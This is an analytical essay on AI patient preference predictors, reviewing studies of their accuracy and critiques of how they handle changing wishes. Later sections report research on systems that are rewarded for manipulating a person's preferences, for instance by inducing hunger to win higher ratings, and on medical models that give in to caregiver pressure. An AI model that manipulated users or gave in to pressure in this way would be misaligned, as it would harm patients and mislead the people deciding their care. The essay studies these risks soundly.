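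In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues defend the personalised patient preference predictor (P4), which they proposed in 2024. They would fine-tune a language model on material from or about the patient, such as emails, health records and answers to questions about treatment. Doctors and surrogates could then ask it what the patient would want, but would remain responsible for the decision.

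Earp and colleagues had not finished testing a prototype, but researchers have tested simpler systems. Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, used survey answers from 1,811 people in Switzerland. According to Earp and colleagues, the study's best model was right 70.6 percent of the time, similar to or better than typical estimates for human surrogates. The survey sampled the population, not patients, so most participants were presumably imagining serious illness instead of living with it. The result therefore doesn't show how well the model would predict what participants would say when they were in pain or struggling to breathe.

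In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices*, Cheng tested how well GPT-4 could predict the choices of simulated patients. Its accuracy rose from 53 percent with five sample answers to 64 percent with ten, then levelled off, so asking more questions of the same kind may not help much. For a real patient whose answers vary with her state, it might be more useful to repeat some of the questions when she feels different.

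In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Foong and colleagues, 2025), 15 people trained a prototype agent to make medical decisions on their behalf. Over five rounds of imagined scenarios, nine changed at least one of the preferences they had set. Their lifestyle preferences were stable, while their goals for care and their willingness to accept pain or cost varied more. One participant lowered the settings for both pain and cost from 5 to 1 after the fourth scenario, explaining that resuscitation would be burdensome. Some participants also changed settings deliberately to steer the agent, so the changes didn't always reflect new preferences. The study is very small, but it fits the idea that people can keep the same broad concerns while revising what they would accept to protect them.

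*P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, from NUS Medicine at the National University of Singapore, describes a system that would record how priorities such as comfort, independence and long life shift from one context to another, and point out inconsistencies to the user. It reports 86.7 percent agreement between participants and an early prototype, but doesn't give the number of participants. The figure may come from the study by Sim and colleagues, which the project cites, since 65 out of 75 decisions (15 people in five rounds) would come to 86.7 percent. If so, the test is far too small to establish that the system predicts better than surrogates do. The contexts also seem to be medical situations, but a patient's priorities could differ between two evenings in the same situation if she is frightened on one of them.

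### Whether a P4 is unhelpful or unnecessary

Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that if the patient's messages and records contain good evidence of what she would want, her family and doctors should read that evidence and don't need a P4. Without such evidence, the model will fill the gap with patterns from its general training. It may then give a stranger's opinion in the patient's own style, and the family won't be able to tell.

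The argument applies to wishes that change. Marchegiani points out that fine-tuning can lose the circumstances of a remark, such as whether the patient was joking, frustrated or writing many years ago. She imagines Alice, who for most of her life belonged to a church that taught that withdrawing life support from paralysed people is a sin. Alice often repeated this teaching. More recently she told a close friend that she had doubts, but kept expressing the old view to her family because she feared their judgment. Alice is then badly injured in a car crash. A P4 trained on her messages would probably ask for life support, because she expressed the old view most often.

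The same would happen with hunger or fear. If the employee wrote about snacks three times as often when hungry as when full, about 68 percent of her messages would ask for the chocolate bar. If she wrote three times as often when full, about 43 percent would. The twin's answer could flip even though what she wants in each state hasn't changed. This amounts to a version of the plural view that weights each state by how often a person writes in it, and it is hard to think of a reason to choose those weights.

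Marchegiani proposes a "patient preference retriever" instead. It would search the patient's messages and records, then show her family and doctors the relevant passages word for word, with dates and sources, sorted into evidence for and against the treatment. In Alice's case, they would see both the church's teaching and her later doubts, and would have to weigh them. This suits the plural view because it shows the conflict instead of giving a single answer. But it would also compromise Alice's privacy by showing her family the doubts she had kept from them. Marchegiani acknowledges that privacy is a serious problem and suggests having an impartial person check the results first.

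The simplest P4 loses context, but a builder could add the date and recipient to each message before training, so that the model could learn that Alice says one thing to her mother and another to her friend. Someone would still have to decide which version of Alice the P4 should represent. The retriever also lacks some context, because a date and a source don't show whether the writer was in pain.

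The dilemma also leaves out evidence that is relevant only in combination. If a retriever showed the employee's 20 answers, the reader would see 11 yeses and 9 noes, and might conclude that she was undecided. Only someone who knew her state each time and compared her answers across states would notice the effect of hunger. A patient's records might contain hundreds of small clues of this kind, none worth quoting on its own. A statistical model could find a pattern in them that a family would miss. Whether the pattern was real would be an empirical question, and Marchegiani accepts that the P4's accuracy without direct evidence is also an empirical question. She thinks the P4 would have to outperform the retriever by a wide margin to make up for its lack of transparency.

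### Deeper values and a fear of needles

Earp and colleagues, whose paper was accepted before Marchegiani's, don't address her dilemma, but they do discuss wishes that change. They argue that an advance directive may be many years old, while a P4 could include material from the patient's last few weeks or months. That would help with Alice's doubts. However, the last weeks before someone loses the ability to decide are often when she is most ill, frightened or exhausted, so a P4 that favours recent messages may favour the ones she wrote in a hot state. A defender of the lived-state view might welcome this if the treatment will leave her in a similar condition. On the calm view, it is a reason to be wary of the most recent evidence.

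Earp and colleagues agree with a critic, Schwan, that a P4 should identify the treatment that fits a patient's deeper preferences and values, not simply predict the choice she would make. Weakness of will, irrational fear or a temporary emotional state could have driven that choice. Their example is a patient whose morbid fear of needles prevented her from consenting to intravenous drugs while she was able to decide. They think it would be wrong to withhold those drugs for that reason once she is unconscious.

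The example is persuasive because an unconscious patient won't feel afraid of the needle and presumably wants to get well. All four views can reach the same conclusion. A harder case is a patient who refused chemotherapy because she dreaded months of nausea. Her dread may have been exaggerated, or she may have decided that the extra time wasn't worth the nausea. The P4 recommends chemotherapy only if its builder treats the dread as a temporary emotion rather than a value. The patient's own explanation would help the builder decide, especially if she had repeated it on days when she felt calm.

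The way researchers test predictors also conflicts with this goal. In the established method, as Earp and colleagues describe it, researchers give people who can still decide a set of imagined medical situations and compare their answers with the predictions. Suppose a patient answers 100 such questions, and fear leads her to answer ten of them against her deeper values. A P4 that represented those values perfectly would score 90 percent, while one that also copied her fear would score 100 percent. Choosing the P4 with the higher score would therefore favor the kind that Earp and colleagues say they don't want.

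They also suggest comparing a P4's predictions with what people say shortly before they lose the ability to decide and after they recover it. They concede that illness may have changed a recovered patient, so her later answer might not be the one she would have given before. If researchers also recorded patients' pain and fear at each interview, the study could at least show in which states their answers resemble the predictions.

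*AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* (Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that preference predictors such as a P4 could improve decisions about a patient's best interests, as well as guesses about what she would have chosen. The lived-state view fits that purpose better, because how the patient will feel after treatment is part of what is good for her. But doctors may learn little about that from her old emails, and might learn more from other patients who have had the treatment.

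### Choosing a person's state, and causing it

Anyone who decides when to question the employee can largely decide what she says. A snack company that interviews her once at five o'clock has an 80 percent chance of hearing yes, compared with 30 percent after lunch. If it asks on up to three days after lunch and stops at the first yes, its chance rises to

1 − 0.7³ = 66 percent

even though nobody has put any pressure on her and each answer is sincere. The company could then truthfully advertise that the twin agrees with what she said. To judge that claim, a customer would need to know how many times the company asked, when it asked, and why it stopped.

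A system that acts on her preferences could also change her state. Engineers often model a decision-making system with a fixed reward function, which measures how good each outcome is. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) studies what happens when a person's preferences can change and the system can influence them. In its model, *R*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the value, to a person with preferences θ, of the system taking action *a* in situation *s* and bringing about situation *s*′. Because θ can vary, the same event can be good by her standards at one time and bad at another.

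In the earlier example, the employee rates a chocolate bar 10 when she is hungry and an apple 3 when she is full. A system scored by her ratings would get 3 for bringing an apple after lunch and 10 for bringing chocolate before dinner, so it could raise its score by suggesting that she skip lunch. Her rating would leave out the unpleasant hours she spent hungry, and she might be sincerely grateful for the chocolate.

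Carroll and colleagues show that existing training methods can reward this general kind of questionable influence. They compare eight definitions of what it means to serve someone whose preferences change, and find that each may either fail to prevent undesirable influence or make the system too cautious to be practical. In the snack example, a simple fix is to judge every outcome by the preferences she had after lunch on the first day. The system then gains nothing by making her hungry, but it also keeps applying those preferences years later, when her tastes have changed for reasons she is happy with.

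The person using the system can also influence its answer. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) tested how medical language models respond when someone keeps pressing for an inferior option. In 112 cases about the care of older people, the models had changed their recommendation by the fifth turn 44.7 percent of the time when a caregiver pressed them, compared with 15.2 percent in neutral conversations. The figures were almost the same when the patient pressed them (45.3 and 14.5 percent). These models weren't P4s, but the person consulting a P4 would usually be a caregiver, and the patient would be unable to object. If a frightened daughter asked a P4 the same question five times, it might give the daughter's preference as her mother's.

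The problem remains when people make the decision. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) reports a study in which surrogates' own values and their assumptions about life with dementia seemed to affect whether they recommended life-sustaining treatment. Still, a relative's influence is often easier to notice, because doctors know whose opinion they are hearing. Earp and colleagues suggest limiting users of a P4 to questions that researchers have tested. That would make it harder to change the system's answer by arguing with it, though whoever wrote the permitted questions would still have some influence.

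Earp and colleagues also welcome a suggestion that a P4 could fill in a draft advance directive while the patient is well, for her to approve or edit. This might help many people who would never write one from scratch. But if she has no settled view about ventilators, the draft may give her one. Her approval then counts as evidence that the P4 predicted her correctly, and the builder may use it to train the next version. To find out how much the draft influenced her, the builder can ask her some of the questions before she sees it and again a few weeks afterwards. Some of her answers may change because she has thought carefully about them, so the builder should show her both sets and ask which she wants to keep.
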